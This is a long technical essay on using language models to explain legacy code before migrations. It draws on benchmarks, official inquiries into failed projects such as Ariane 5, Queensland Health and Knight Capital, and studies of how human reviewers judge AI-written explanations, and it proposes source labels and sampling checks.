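For example, the billing program might have no way to waive a fee, so clerks move customers with disputed bills into region K, which isn't a real place. If an AI explained this as "customers in states that ban late fees are exempt," developers would replace the code with a list of states. Every customer with a disputed bill could then start paying late fees.

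Even an obvious bug may be unsafe to correct on its own. The routine charges 3.00 to an overdue customer who is 200.00 in credit. Suppose accountants noticed this years ago and, rather than risk changing the routine, set up a monthly job that refunds 1.5% of the balance to all such customers. If developers correct the routine but keep the job, the company will refund these customers for fees it never charged. If an explanation describes the fee as "1.5% of the amount owed", readers can't tell that the routine also charges customers in credit, so they have no reason to look for the refund job.

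Models also make the opposite mistake. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) examined models' reasons for rejecting correct code and found that the models often invented plausible faults. In 14.1% of cases they added a requirement, and in 13.2% they reported a boundary error, such as confusing "less than" with "at most". A model could easily call `DAYS-LATE > 30` a bug because it expected "30 or more". The paper recommends prompts that separate possible risks from confirmed violations. An explanation of legacy code could similarly report that the fee overflows and leave open whether this is a bug until someone has checked.

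### Code-QA-Bench

*Code-QA-Bench* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models understand ten well-known Python projects, separated claims that code can support from claims that need documentation. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 explored each project and wrote reference answers. A model then received each answer along with the relevant code, without its comments or documentation. The model marked each claim "keep" if the code could confirm it, "remove" if it depended on documentation, or "rewrite" if the code supported only part of it. Finally, an agent wrote questions to fit the revised answers.

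In this audit of the late-fee text, the reviewer should change "Accounts in region K are exempt because state law forbids late fees" to "Accounts in region K are exempt."

The audited set has 528 questions. The researchers wrote another 100 from the documentation and didn't audit those answers. Four models answered every question under three conditions, and GPT-5.4 graded them for accuracy, completeness and how specific they were. The average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

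| Questions | No access to the project | Code only | Code and documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 528 answerable from code | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 100 based on documentation | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The models did surprisingly well without seeing the projects, especially on the documentation questions. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to training, since the projects and their manuals are public. Among the audited questions, "why" questions also had the highest score without access, at 0.54 against 0.48 to 0.50 for the other types. The differences are small, but they suggest models can recall published reasons for a design somewhat better than details of the code.

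The score of 0.86 for documentation questions may overstate how many reasons models can work out from code. Part of the score may come from recall, because a model may remember a manual that has been deleted from the folder. The code also kept its descriptive names, which may have helped. The score includes a grade for being specific, which was close to its maximum whenever a model could read the code. Without that grade, the average benefit of documentation rises from 0.07 to 0.11. A model has no published manual to recall for a bank's private COBOL program, but it can still give a fluent reason for the program's design.

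Some reasons also pass the audit even though the code doesn't fully support them. One question is why part of the Django web framework has both a public function and a private one. The reference answer is that the split lets a command add its own output and choose which options to pass on. The code shows that the command benefits from the split, but not whether the programmer made the split for that purpose or took advantage of it later. No person validated the answers, so it is unclear how often this happens.

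### The story of the 1875 default date

People also invent plausible stories about old software. On February 11, 2025, Elon Musk, then leading a US government cost-cutting effort, said that Social Security's records included people who were 150 years old. Social media users soon attributed this to the system, which they said ran on COBOL and stored a missing birth date as zero, representing May 20, 1875, the date of an international treaty on the meter. Jacobson (2025) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact that experts on the agency found this explanation plausible.

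Some details of the story were true. The agency uses COBOL, and the 2004 edition of ISO 8601, a standard for writing dates, mentions the treaty. But Chaney points out in *COBOL, Dates, May 20, 1875, and Disinformation* that COBOL has no default date, and that the standard mentions 1875 only to describe the calendar. The iter.ca blog post *There is no 1875 epoch* adds that the agency created its main file of benefit payments in 1962, while ISO 8601 did not appear until 1988.

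The birth years are stronger evidence, because a single default date would produce a spike. In a 1% sample of Social Security numbers, iter.ca found no spike at 1875. The agency had also removed 5,935 people from this sample because their recorded birth years were before 1870, and four because their birth years were missing. The system could therefore store earlier years and mark a year as missing.

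Fox News' *Elon Musk says millions in Social Security database* reported figures that Musk later posted for people with no recorded death: more than 3.9 million aged 130 to 139, 3.5 million aged 140 to 149 and 1.3 million aged 150 to 159. Someone born on May 20, 1875 would still have been 149 that February, so the default date would have added people to the 140 to 149 group, which was smaller than the 130 to 139 group. Some clerks may have entered 1875 as a filler, but that can't explain millions of records with birth dates spread over several decades.

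The agency's inspector general, who audits it, had already published a better explanation. Social Security Administration OIG's *Numberholders Age 100 or Older Who Did Not Have Death Information on the Numident* (2023) found 18.9 million people born in 1920 or earlier with no death recorded in the agency's main file of Social Security numbers. The auditors thought that most had died decades ago, before electronic death reporting, and that the agency had never received or recorded the information. Only about 44,000 were receiving payments, and about 98% had neither payments nor any reported earnings in the past 50 years. For 2.5 million of the 18.9 million, the agency had death information elsewhere in its own records. One man born in 1901 had two Social Security numbers, and in 1988 the agency recorded his death under only one.

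An audit in 2015 had reported the same problem for 6.5 million people aged 112 or older. The agency decided against correcting the records because the work would be expensive and bring it little benefit. It estimated that adding a presumed death to each record would cost $5.5 million to $9.7 million, and it worried about accidentally releasing living people's information. Anyone could test the story about the default date by counting birth years, but the agency's reasons for leaving the records uncorrected were in its documents, not in the records themselves.

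The people who repeated the 1875 story were right that an age of 150 in the database didn't mean someone was collecting benefits. That correct conclusion probably made their false explanation more convincing, just as the fact that region K really is exempt makes it look as if someone has checked the legal reason given for the exemption.

### Labeling the source of each claim

A simple precaution is to label every claim in an explanation with its source:

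| Label | What to record with it | Late-fee example |
|---|---|---|
| Read from code | The lines, and any compiler rule the claim relies on | The fee is zero in region K |
| Observed in runs | The inputs, outputs, date and compiler | A balance of 70,000.00 led to a fee of 50.00 |
| Found in a document | The document, its date and the passage | A change request gives the reason for the exemption |
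| Guessed | The clue behind the guess, and what could confirm it | State law is the reason for the exemption |

Interview notes with the person's name and the date count as documents. Comments in the code also count as documents, because they don't affect how the program runs. *AgentModernize* is less strict and labels a rule "explicit" whether it comes from a condition or a comment, so an outdated comment could produce an explicit rule with high confidence. A claim based only on a variable's name is a guess.

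A sentence may need more than one label. In "Accounts in region K are exempt because state law forbids late fees," the exemption comes from the code, but the reason is a guess until someone finds a document that supports it. Claims about intent can only have one of the last two labels. If Naur was right about the limits of documentation, some of these guesses may never be confirmed.

The labels don't guarantee that a claim is true, since a model could label the false claim "30 or more days overdue" as read from code. But reviewers can use the labels to decide where to look, and software can reject a claim that has no line numbers or quotes a passage that isn't in the document. A second model, given only the code without comments, could run an audit like the one in *Code-QA-Bench* and relabel claims that the code doesn't support.

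Labels can easily disappear when a pipeline merges descriptions of small units into a description of the whole system. If one unit's description contains a guess about state law, the system description may include the unqualified claim that the system "applies state late-fee laws". A merged claim should therefore keep the weakest label of the claims it depends on, so this one would still be labeled "guessed".

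## Migration failures and knowledge outside the code

An explanation can cite the right source for every claim and still omit facts that a migration depends on, because some of those facts aren't in the program. Official inquiries into failed software projects are a good place to look for them, since investigators could read internal documents and question staff. Their reports describe what people believed about a system, what was true, and often which check would have revealed the difference.

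### The software Ariane 5 inherited

Europe's Ariane 5 rocket first flew on June 4, 1996. About 40 seconds after the flight sequence began, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. The official inquiry traced the fault to software from the previous model, Ariane 4 (Lions, 1996, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*).

Two identical guidance units, one active and one on standby, measured the rocket's movements. Both ran a routine that aligned their sensors before launch. The routine was useless after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On earlier Ariane rockets, keeping it running let engineers restart an interrupted countdown without a new alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need it, but its developers kept it so that the new rocket would share the same software as the earlier ones.

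The routine converted a value related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value became too large and the conversion failed. The standby unit then shut down, as its specification required after any error of this kind. The active unit ran the same software and failed the same way a fraction of a second later. It then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the force of the air broke the rocket apart.

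The late-fee routine has a similar weakness, since its results may not fit their field. The Ariane developers had found seven variables that could cause this error, but they protected only four, partly to limit the computer's workload. They reasoned that the other three either had a physical limit or a large safety margin. For horizontal speed, this was true of Ariane 4 but not of Ariane 5. The inquiry found no reference in the source code to the justification for leaving the three variables unprotected.

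A model could have been used to find from the code that the unit shuts down if the value exceeds 32,767, but not that Ariane 5 would exceed this limit. The specification wouldn't have helped either, because the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of it. Records of earlier flights could even have been misleading, because a miner such as Daikon would have found that the value always stayed within the limit, and replaying those flights would have caused no error.

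Lions concluded that engineers would have found the fault on the ground if they had fed a guidance unit simulated signals based on Ariane 5's planned trajectory. Simulations after the accident reproduced the whole failure. The project had planned to include real guidance units in its simulations of complete flights, but in 1992 it decided to replace them with software stand-ins, partly because it considered the units fully tested already.

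### Queensland Health's payroll

In March 2010, the health department of the Australian state of Queensland replaced LATTICE, a payroll system it had used since 1997. The supplier had stopped supporting LATTICE in 2008. After the change, many employees received the wrong pay or none at all.

According to the Queensland Audit Office's *Information systems governance and control* (2010), the project assumed the new system would be a "like for like" replacement. IBM, the main contractor, planned to adapt a system from the state's housing department with very little customization. That department had at most 1,300 employees and one award, the Australian term for a legally binding set of pay conditions. The health department had about 78,000 employees, 13 awards, more than 200 allowances and about 24,000 combinations of calculation rules.

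The assumption also didn't account for how much of the work LATTICE left to people. In LATTICE's last eight pay cycles, payroll staff had to adjust or redo the pay of about 20% of employees, using their own interpretation of the awards. They also relied on several smaller systems, which the project did not replace. Even if developers had rebuilt LATTICE from a perfect explanation of its code and matched its output exactly, staff would still have had to make about 15,000 corrections every two weeks.

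The new system had stricter rules, such as requiring staff to load all rosters before it could pay anyone. The department also centralized its payroll work at about the same time. KPMG's *Review of the Queensland Health Payroll System* (2012) describes how this broke the link between payroll officers and the districts they served, so officers had to interpret pay information without local knowledge. Naur would probably have counted that knowledge as part of the payroll system's theory, although the people who held it weren't programmers.

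Testing could have revealed many of these problems, but the tests became less informative as the launch approached. In July 2009, the project compared individual pay in the old and new systems for 10% of employees. The last comparison, in February 2010, covered only average totals and found a difference of just A$30,000. Totals can match even if many payments are wrong, for example if a system overpays 1,000 people by A$100 each and underpays another 1,000 by the same amount. The last comparison also left out overtime and casual staff, who reported serious pay problems after the launch.

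SAP, which made the new payroll software, had recommended a full parallel run before the launch. The project board rejected this as too large and complex.

During testing, the two sides often disagreed about whether a failed test showed a defect or a new requirement. IBM later told a public inquiry that a developer can know what correct pay is only from the customer's requirements. Chesterman (2013), in *Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry*, agreed that the state had stated its requirements poorly, but held that IBM was also designing the system and could not just wait for instructions. The dispute was about a missing oracle, meaning a trusted statement of what each employee should receive. LATTICE couldn't provide one because staff corrected so many of its results.

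Missing knowledge was only one cause of the failure. The project board downgraded some defects from "major" to "minor" and relaxed the conditions for passing a test stage. Chesterman found that both sides had ignored clear warnings, and that fear of LATTICE breaking down had prevented any careful assessment of the risks. Better documentation might have led to a more realistic plan, but the board could still have chosen not to act on failed tests.

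The contract price rose from A$6.2 million to A$25.7 million. KPMG estimated the total cost of the payroll system at A$1,253.5 million over eight financial years. Of that, A$1,008.0 million was for running the payroll, and A$245.5 million was for correcting problems and studying what to do next. The failure cost less than the total, because running any payroll costs money, but more than A$245.5 million, because the running costs included about 500 extra payroll staff.

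Canada's federal pay system, Phoenix, went live in 2016 and paid many public servants incorrectly. The Auditor General reported in 2018 that the officials in charge had removed functions, including one for processing retroactive pay, to keep the project within budget. An explanation of the old system might have made the consequences clearer, but the officials already knew they were cutting functions.

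### Knight Capital's unused code

Knight Capital was a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On August 1, 2012, one of its programs sent millions of unwanted orders to the market in about 45 minutes, and the company lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US stock market regulator, explains how this happened. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

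The program split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. One of its old functions, called Power Peg, kept sending these smaller orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. The fault developed over nine years:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stops using Power Peg but leaves the code on its servers |
| 2005 | Programmers move the counter to another part of the program and don't retest Power Peg, which can no longer tell when to stop |
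| July 2012 | Knight installs a new function that uses Power Peg's old flag, a yes-or-no setting that turns a function on, but a technician misses one of the eight servers |
| August 1, 2012 | Orders with the flag start the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth |

The program turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, an average of nearly 19,000 per order.

An explanation of code describes a particular version of a program. Knight's staff believed the flag would start the new function, and a faithful explanation of the new code would have confirmed this, but the eighth server was running a different version. Comparing the files on the servers, or sending the same test order to a safe copy of each, should have revealed the difference. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the failure.

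An accurate description of Power Peg written in 2003 could have been false two years later. A model that read all the code in 2012 might have noticed that Power Peg could still run and no longer counted its trades. A warning would have been useful only if it mentioned both facts and somebody read it. Before the market opened on the day of the failure, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Staff didn't normally review messages of this type, and nobody acted on them.

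During the incident, staff misdiagnosed the cause and removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This made things worse, because the flag then started Power Peg on those servers too. Even so, much of the loss came from weak controls. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the program with those entering it, and no automatic limit to stop trading when the company's total position became too large. Either could have limited the damage even if nobody understood Power Peg.

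### TSB's two data centers

Over the weekend of April 20–22, 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers from a computer system run by its former owner, Lloyds, to a new one. SABIS, a technology company owned by TSB's Spanish parent, Sabadell, had built the new system. Many of TSB's 5.2 million customers then had trouble using its app, website, phone lines and branches. The bank did not return to normal until December 10.

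In *TSB board “lacked common sense” before IT meltdown*, Lunn (2019) put the total cost at £330 million, including compensation and fraud losses. The country's two financial regulators later fined the bank a further £48.65 million in total.

TSB (2019) stated that the move had transferred every account "to the penny", so a comparison of balances in the old and new systems would have found nothing wrong. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) attributes the technical problems mainly to configuration, capacity and coding.

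One major fault was that some settings differed between the two data centers that ran the new system, although their specification required them to be identical. Both were supposed to work at the same time, so that either could take over if the other failed. TSB had planned to test them working together, but a few weeks before the move, its technology staff accepted a proposal from SABIS to test only one. They had considered the risk that a full test would disrupt services already in use, but not the risk of skipping it.

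The Financial Conduct Authority thought the full test would probably have found the fault. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) more cautiously described a lost opportunity to find some of the configuration problems. Directly comparing the settings in the two centers might also have revealed the differences, without using any customer data.

TSB also had a documentation problem with its new system. The bank agreed to accept descriptions of the configuration instead of design documents, but these could not show whether SABIS had followed the original design. In February 2018 it stopped insisting on a complete set of the descriptions. The Financial Conduct Authority noted that this made testing more important. Even a perfect explanation of the old Lloyds code would not have covered the two data centers that SABIS built later.

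Slaughter and May, a law firm that TSB hired to investigate, concluded that the bank "went live with a system that was neither stable nor complete", as Credit Strategy reported. The bank's board disputed parts of the report, pointing to nine successful rehearsals and a trial with more than 1,600 employees. But 1,600 people is equal to about 0.03% of TSB's customers, so a trial of that size is weak evidence of how a system will work when millions of people start using it.

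### Claims about a program's surroundings

Most of the facts that these organizations missed were environmental. Here are some invented examples for the late-fee routine:

| Type | Example | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Data format | Another program enters 999 days if it doesn't know the due date | Real records, and the program that fills in the field |
| Job schedule | The fee run starts only after the day's payments are in | The scheduler's settings and logs |
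| Manual fix | A clerk corrects the fee for anyone who owes more than 66,666.66 | Differences between the program's output and the final bills |
| Hardware limit | The fee run has to finish before the printers start at 5 a.m. | Running times on the busiest nights |
| Other programs | The program that prints letters expects a fee of exactly five digits | Every program that reads the file |
| Installed version | One server still runs last year's code | The files on each server |

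A model that reads only the late-fee routine has no access to these facts, and a reader can't tell from the explanation that they are missing. Each could affect a migration. Suppose developers correct the overflow by enlarging the fee field, so the program writes seven digits instead of five. If the printing program still reads five digits, it will print the wrong fee, and it may take the last two digits as the start of the next field.

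Models can find some facts about a program's environment if they receive more than its code. Kalohia's pipeline also processed job control files, which tell a mainframe which programs to run and which files to use. A model could also search every other program for uses of the fee file.

Manual fixes are harder to find because they may exist only in somebody's routine. One approach, suggested by Queensland Health's figures, is for a team to compare what the old program calculated with what the organization finally paid or charged. The differences show where people intervene, and asking staff about each one may show why. This comparison will miss changes that clerks make to the data before the program runs, such as moving a customer to region K, unless the team also compares the original data with the program's input.

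Lions recommended identifying every implicit assumption in flight software about the values it received, then checking whether each one held. Lions also thought every critical device should come with a statement of its limits. An AI explanation could include a similar list. For the late-fee routine, one entry might be "An overdue account outside region K pays 1.5% of its balance only if the balance is between 0 and 66,666.66." A model can work this out from the data declarations and the compiler's rules. Someone who knows the customers then has to check whether their balances stay in that range, and check again before using the code for a different business.

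### What inquiries can't show

Governments and regulators investigate disastrous migrations much more often than uneventful ones, which makes it hard to tell which problems cause failures. If nine in ten failed migrations began with incomplete documentation, but nine in ten successful ones did too, incomplete documentation would not help predict which projects will fail.

The reports also include a few successes. Ariane 4 flew safely with the same alignment routine, Power Peg did no harm for nine years after Knight stopped using it, and Sabadell had already moved several Spanish banks onto an earlier version of its system. Each success depended on conditions that later changed, so years of trouble-free operation don't prove that a team understands a program.

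Hindsight also makes the missing checks look more obvious than they were. Investigators know which variable overflowed and which server the technician missed, but the people running a project must choose among thousands of possible checks. Lions acknowledged that reviewers on a program the size of Ariane 5 successfully deal with thousands of potential problems, and that design errors like the overflow are not easy to detect.

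All five failures happened before organizations began using language models to explain old code. They show what a migration team needs to know, but not how often a model leaves it out or whether AI makes such failures more or less likely. The newer evidence is limited because Mistral was reporting on its own simulator project and OpenAI's migration results come from a benchmark. A benchmark that compares only the outputs of two programs can't show whether a model would find out that a clerk corrects the largest fees by hand.

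## Human review and the decision to rely on an explanation

Before developers build from an explanation, somebody has to decide whether it is good enough, and most organizations will want a person to read it first. The best reviewer would be someone who wrote the program or worked with it for years. If nobody like that is left, a reviewer can still compare each sentence with the code, but won't remember a pilot project in region K or know about the clerk who corrects the largest fees.

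### What reviewers catch

Even comparing statements with code is harder than it sounds. For *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an AI-written assertion. An assertion is a condition that the function's result should always meet. The programmers had to assume that the code was right and decide whether the assertion was true of it. Checking an explanation of legacy code is much the same task.

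The programmers recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. They were about equally confident either way, and the study found no sign that experienced programmers did better. Suppose 100 of an explanation's 1,000 claims are false, and its reviewers do as well as these programmers. They will catch 49 of the false claims and wrongly reject 234 true ones. Of the 717 claims they accept, 51 will be false, so the review will reduce the error rate only from 10% to about 7%.

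Detection varied widely between functions. One function returned the values that two lists have in common, without repeats. The false assertion included some repeats in the expected result, and only 10% of the people who saw it noticed the error. For another function, 82% rejected the false assertion, but only 18% of those who saw the correct one accepted it, so participants may have distrusted both.

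Some assertions came with a comment in English, but even accurate comments did not significantly improve programmers' judgment. When a comment left out part of the condition, programmers did worse than with an accurate comment and felt more confident than with no comment. This is worrying for documentation, since most explanations of large programs leave something out. The assertions were dense lines of Python logic, and programmers may be better at judging plain sentences. But the functions fitted on one screen, while a COBOL calculation and its data declarations often don't.

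### When an explanation persuades

Reviewers may also accept a wrong answer because its explanation is convincing. The best-known evidence predates today's language models. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), 1,626 people judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. An AI system about as accurate as the participants gave them recommendations.

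On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlighted words as an explanation were right 88% of the time. The average hardly moved because explanations made people more likely to follow the AI whether or not it was right. On the book reviews, however, explanations helped people when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the AI's mistakes there were so obvious that people learned to trust it less.

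Later findings conflict too. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that some explanations have helped people use AI advice more efficiently, while others have made them rely on it too much. One difference may be whether people can check the answer for themselves. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, deliberately chose people who mostly couldn't. They gave high school graduates hard science and mathematics problems from an engineering entrance exam, with AI answers of which half were wrong, and paid them for each correct judgment. These are some of the results:

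| What people saw | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 60% | 54% |
| The answer and an argument for it | 74% | 58% |
| The answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, but their data support this only weakly. Each group had 25 people who judged four wrong answers each, so differences of four or even seven points could easily be chance. The one-sided argument also increased acceptance of right answers more than acceptance of wrong ones. There is clearer evidence that people liked the one-sided explanations, since they rated 83% of them helpful.

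Arguments against an answer are easy to generate, so a documentation team could try them even though the evidence that they help is limited. For the explanation "Accounts 30 or more days overdue are charged a late fee", a second model could write, "The condition is `> 30`, so an account exactly 30 days overdue may not be charged." Unlike the exam takers, the reviewer can look up the line or run the code on such an account to see which is right.

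### Overrating one's own understanding

A reviewer who sincerely reports understanding an explanation can be mistaken. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a 2002 study in which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil had people rate how well they understood everyday things such as zippers and can openers. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of these things work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again, and their ratings fell. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, stories or procedures, and later studies found the same illusion in experts.

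*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that the illusion of understanding may grow as AI makes answers easier to get, partly because people can mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. Reviewers of an explanation of a billing program are probably at risk of this illusion because the explanation describes a mechanism.

A team can apply the experiment's remedy by asking reviewers to write down the late fee for an account with a balance of −200.00 that is 45 days overdue, instead of asking whether they understand the late-fee routine. Anyone who has read only the AI text will have to guess. A reviewer who confidently answers zero will find out from the program that the customer pays 3.00.

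### The review at BNP Paribas

Banks have started combining human review with model judges, which can check all of the text. *LLM-Assisted Retro-Documentation for Legacy COBOL Applications in Banking* (Latreche, Marsot and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline at the French bank BNP Paribas that writes technical and business documentation from COBOL. The pipeline runs on computers cut off from outside networks. A model judge and human reviewers assess whether the documentation is true to the code, readable and relevant to the business.

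The bank got the most factually accurate text from a single model, but several models working together better captured what the code means for the business. Latreche and colleagues consider that business meaning essential for moving the code to Java. Averaging the two results into one score hides this difference. Statements about the business also go further beyond the code, so a COBOL programmer can't confirm as much of them.

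One answer is to keep both texts and link each business statement to the technical statements it relies on. Programmers can then review the technical statements, while billing staff review the business ones. It would also be sensible to hide the model judge's verdict until the human reviewers have reached their own, because agreement from someone who has already seen a high score is much weaker confirmation.

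### Validating one claim at a time

*Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks people about small pieces of a program instead of giving them a long document. It is for new Python code that a model has written at a user's request. Fixed rules translate most of the code into structured English, and a model supplies short phrases for parts that would otherwise be hard to read, such as library calls. A model then links this text to the sentences of the user's request, looks for mismatches, and asks the user about each one. The user can accept the suggested change, keep the text as it is, or explain what they meant. Once the user has approved the text, other tools check the code against it.

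The researchers had first examined 394 bugs in AI-written programs. A reader could have recognized 325 of them in the English translation without looking at the Python. For most of those, the faulty line and a few lines around it were enough.

With the system, the share of programs that passed all their tests rose from 29–73% to 65–94%, depending on the model and benchmark. But in these experiments a model played the user, and it could consult a correct solution. The main user study had only eight people, working on eight tasks. More than half of the system's questions led to a change in the code.

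Yuan and colleagues rely on a user who knows what the program should do, and they treat the code as suspect. With an old billing system, by contrast, the code determines what the program does, and there may be nobody who knows what it was meant to do. The format is still useful. Fixed rules could translate the late-fee condition as "If DAYS-LATE is greater than 30, FEE becomes BALANCE times 0.015." A reviewer could see this sentence next to the model's "30 or more days overdue", with the question "What does an account pay on day 30?" In a follow-up by Kaufman and Murali, ten programmers thought aloud while they judged assertions, and the easier ones were usually those they could compare piece by piece in this way.

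A literal translation of the line would not mention that the program drops fractions of a cent or truncates large fees, unless the translation rules also covered the compiler's behavior. The number of questions is also a problem. With GPT-5.4, the system asked about 0.22 questions per line on general programming tasks. At that rate, a million lines would produce about 220,000 questions, which would take about 3,700 hours to answer at a minute each.

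### How many claims to check

An organization that can't check every claim in an explanation can check a random sample and calculate an upper limit on the error rate, as it would for replayed records. If 1% of the claims were false, the chance that 299 randomly chosen claims would all be true is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. A team that finds no errors in 299 claims can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the explanation's claims are false. If it finds one error, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

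This calculation assumes that reviewers detect every error. If a share *p* of all claims is false and reviewers detect only a share *d* of the errors, the chance that they report none in *n* claims is

(1 − *dp*)ⁿ

With *d* = 49%, the figure for the Python programmers, 299 claims without a reported error support a limit of only about 2%. The team would need 610 such claims to bring the limit back to 1%.

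IBM's customer story *Unravelling the past, rebuilding the future, with Bob* (2026) shows why the detection rate matters. It advertises "100% operator-verified accuracy" for AI-written documentation of old PL/I programs and mainframe jobs at APIS IT, a Croatian public company. That presumably means the operators who checked the text found no errors. IBM, which sells the tool, doesn't report how many statements the operators checked or what share of errors they would have noticed.

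If reviewers find no errors, the team should find out why. The explanation may be unusually good, or the reviewers may not be reading closely. *Between the Commits* (2026), a study of one Python project written entirely by AI, found that Claude was accurate 91.1% of the time when it explained how an existing part of the program worked. Error rates for COBOL could be quite different, but at the study's rate, 299 claims would contain about 27 errors, and reviewers who missed half of them would still find about 13.

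The sample has to come from the whole list of claims, since a reviewer who picks the interesting ones will get a different error rate. Errors also cluster, because if a model misreads one data declaration, every claim about that field may be false. So 299 claims from three programs provide less evidence than 299 from a hundred.

Sampling the explanation's claims can't reveal rules that it leaves out. To check for those, the team can use a parser to list every condition in the code, choose 299 at random, and look for each one in the explanation. If all 299 are there, the explanation probably covers at least 99% of the conditions, although it may still describe some of them wrongly.

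### Planting errors

To find out how many errors its reviewers miss, a team can plant some. Suppose that somebody changes 40 true claims into false ones in a copy of the explanation and keeps a list. The reviewers find 30 of these, and also 15 errors that the model made. They caught 75% of the planted errors, so if they caught the same share of real ones, the total number of real errors is

15 / 0.75 = 20

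and about five remain. With detection at 75%, the team would need 398 random claims without a reported error, instead of 299, to support a limit of 1%.

The estimate is rough because it is based on only 40 planted errors. Finding 30 of them is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 60% to 86%. That range alone puts the number of real errors between 17 and 25.

A more serious problem is that planted errors may be easier to spot than the model's own. Someone who has to write 40 of them quickly will change 1.5% to 2.5% or "exempt" to "not exempt", and a reviewer can catch these by glancing at the code. The model's own errors tend to be claims a reader would expect, such as that the program rounds to the nearest cent. A planted error may also contradict the next paragraph because only one sentence was changed, while a model that misread the code will usually repeat the mistake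 throughout its explanation. Reviewers who know about the exercise may also read more carefully than usual.

If reviewers catch 75% of the planted errors but only 30% of the real ones, the 15 real errors they found are out of about 50. That leaves about 35 undetected, rather than the five expected if both rates were 75%. Detection rates varied widely in Kaufman and Murali's experiment, which suggests that a gap this large between the two rates is possible.

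The model's own mistakes make better planted errors for testing reviewers. When a test disproves a claim, the team can save the false sentence and later put it into the copy that another group of reviewers will read. The team should also delete some true statements to see whether reviewers notice omissions. It should count the results separately for each kind of claim, since reviewers who catch nearly every wrong number may miss most of the invented reasons. Somebody has to discard the copy afterwards, or developers may build the planted errors into the new program.

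*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) studied 77 ordinary users as they completed three tasks with a model whose answers contained planted, plausible misinformation. Participants who included more of the misinformation in their work kept returning to the model's answers throughout the task. A documentation team could similarly look for reviewers who reread the explanation many times but seldom open the code.

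### Putting the checks together

A team can't apply every check to every claim, so it has to decide where an error would do the most harm. Suppose that a monthly billing run covers a million overdue accounts that each owe about 1,000.00. Rounding the fees would cost customers only about 5,000.00 in total. But if 1% of the accounts are exactly 30 days overdue and developers charge those as well, customers would pay 150,000.00 too much. The claim that fees apply only after "more than 30" days should therefore rank above the claim about rounding, although each depends on only a few characters of code. Models' confidence scores can help to order claims of the same rank, but a high score shouldn't move a dangerous claim down the list.

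The team can then require stronger evidence for higher-ranked claims. For claims that affect what people pay or whether the company obeys the law, it might require tests at every boundary, a comparison with real records, and a second reviewer. A single test or a parser's confirmation may be enough for claims that mainly help programmers navigate the code, and the team may check only a random sample of the rest. Claims about purpose, whatever their rank, need support from a document or a witness.

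The team should record the evidence next to each claim, along with its source label and the version of the program. When somebody changes the code, the team can see which claims depended on the changed lines, mark those claims as unchecked and rerun their tests. It should do the same when the compiler or a program that supplies the data changes. Without these updates, the explanation will gradually become outdated.

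Some doubts will remain after review, and one named person who answers for the consequences should be responsible for accepting them. For billing software, this could be the head of billing, because developers and suppliers of AI tools don't have the authority to decide how much risk of overcharging customers is acceptable.

Companies that sell AI tools now give related advice. Anthropic's *How to prepare for AI-driven code modernization projects* gives six steps for defining a project's target, certificate and promotion policy (the policy for putting a program into live use). Settling these early would have helped at Queensland Health, where the board relaxed its conditions as the launch approached. Anthropic also argues that agents can finish a modernization in months but that change management still limits the pace. This may well be true, but Anthropic sells the agents, so it has an interest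 in attributing delays to its customers' organizations.

Anthropic's *COBOL Modernization with AI* calls understanding the code the most expensive step and presents Claude Code, the company's coding agent, as a way to automate much of it. It refers to institutional knowledge that "now exists only in the code itself", but Queensland Health's payroll staff knew a good deal that was never in the code. Anthropic also reports on migrations by its own staff, including one that produced a million lines of code in less than two weeks. The engineer in charge, Jarred Sumner, had co-founded Bun, the software he was moving. He could recognize a wrong explanation of Bun at once, which nobody on a team with an orphaned COBOL system can do for theirs.

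Here is how a team that is about to rewrite the late-fee routine might record its decisions, with invented results for the searches of company records:

| Claim | Check | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts 30 or more days overdue pay a fee | Run accounts that are 29, 30 and 31 days overdue | Only the last one pays | Correct the text to "more than 30" |
| The fee is 1.5% of the balance | Run ordinary, very large and negative balances | True only from 0 to 66,666.66, ignoring fractions of a cent | Add the limits, and ask the head of billing about customers in credit |
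| The fee is rounded to the nearest cent | Run a balance of 1,234.56 | 18.51 instead of 18.52 | Correct the text, and drop fractions in the new program too |
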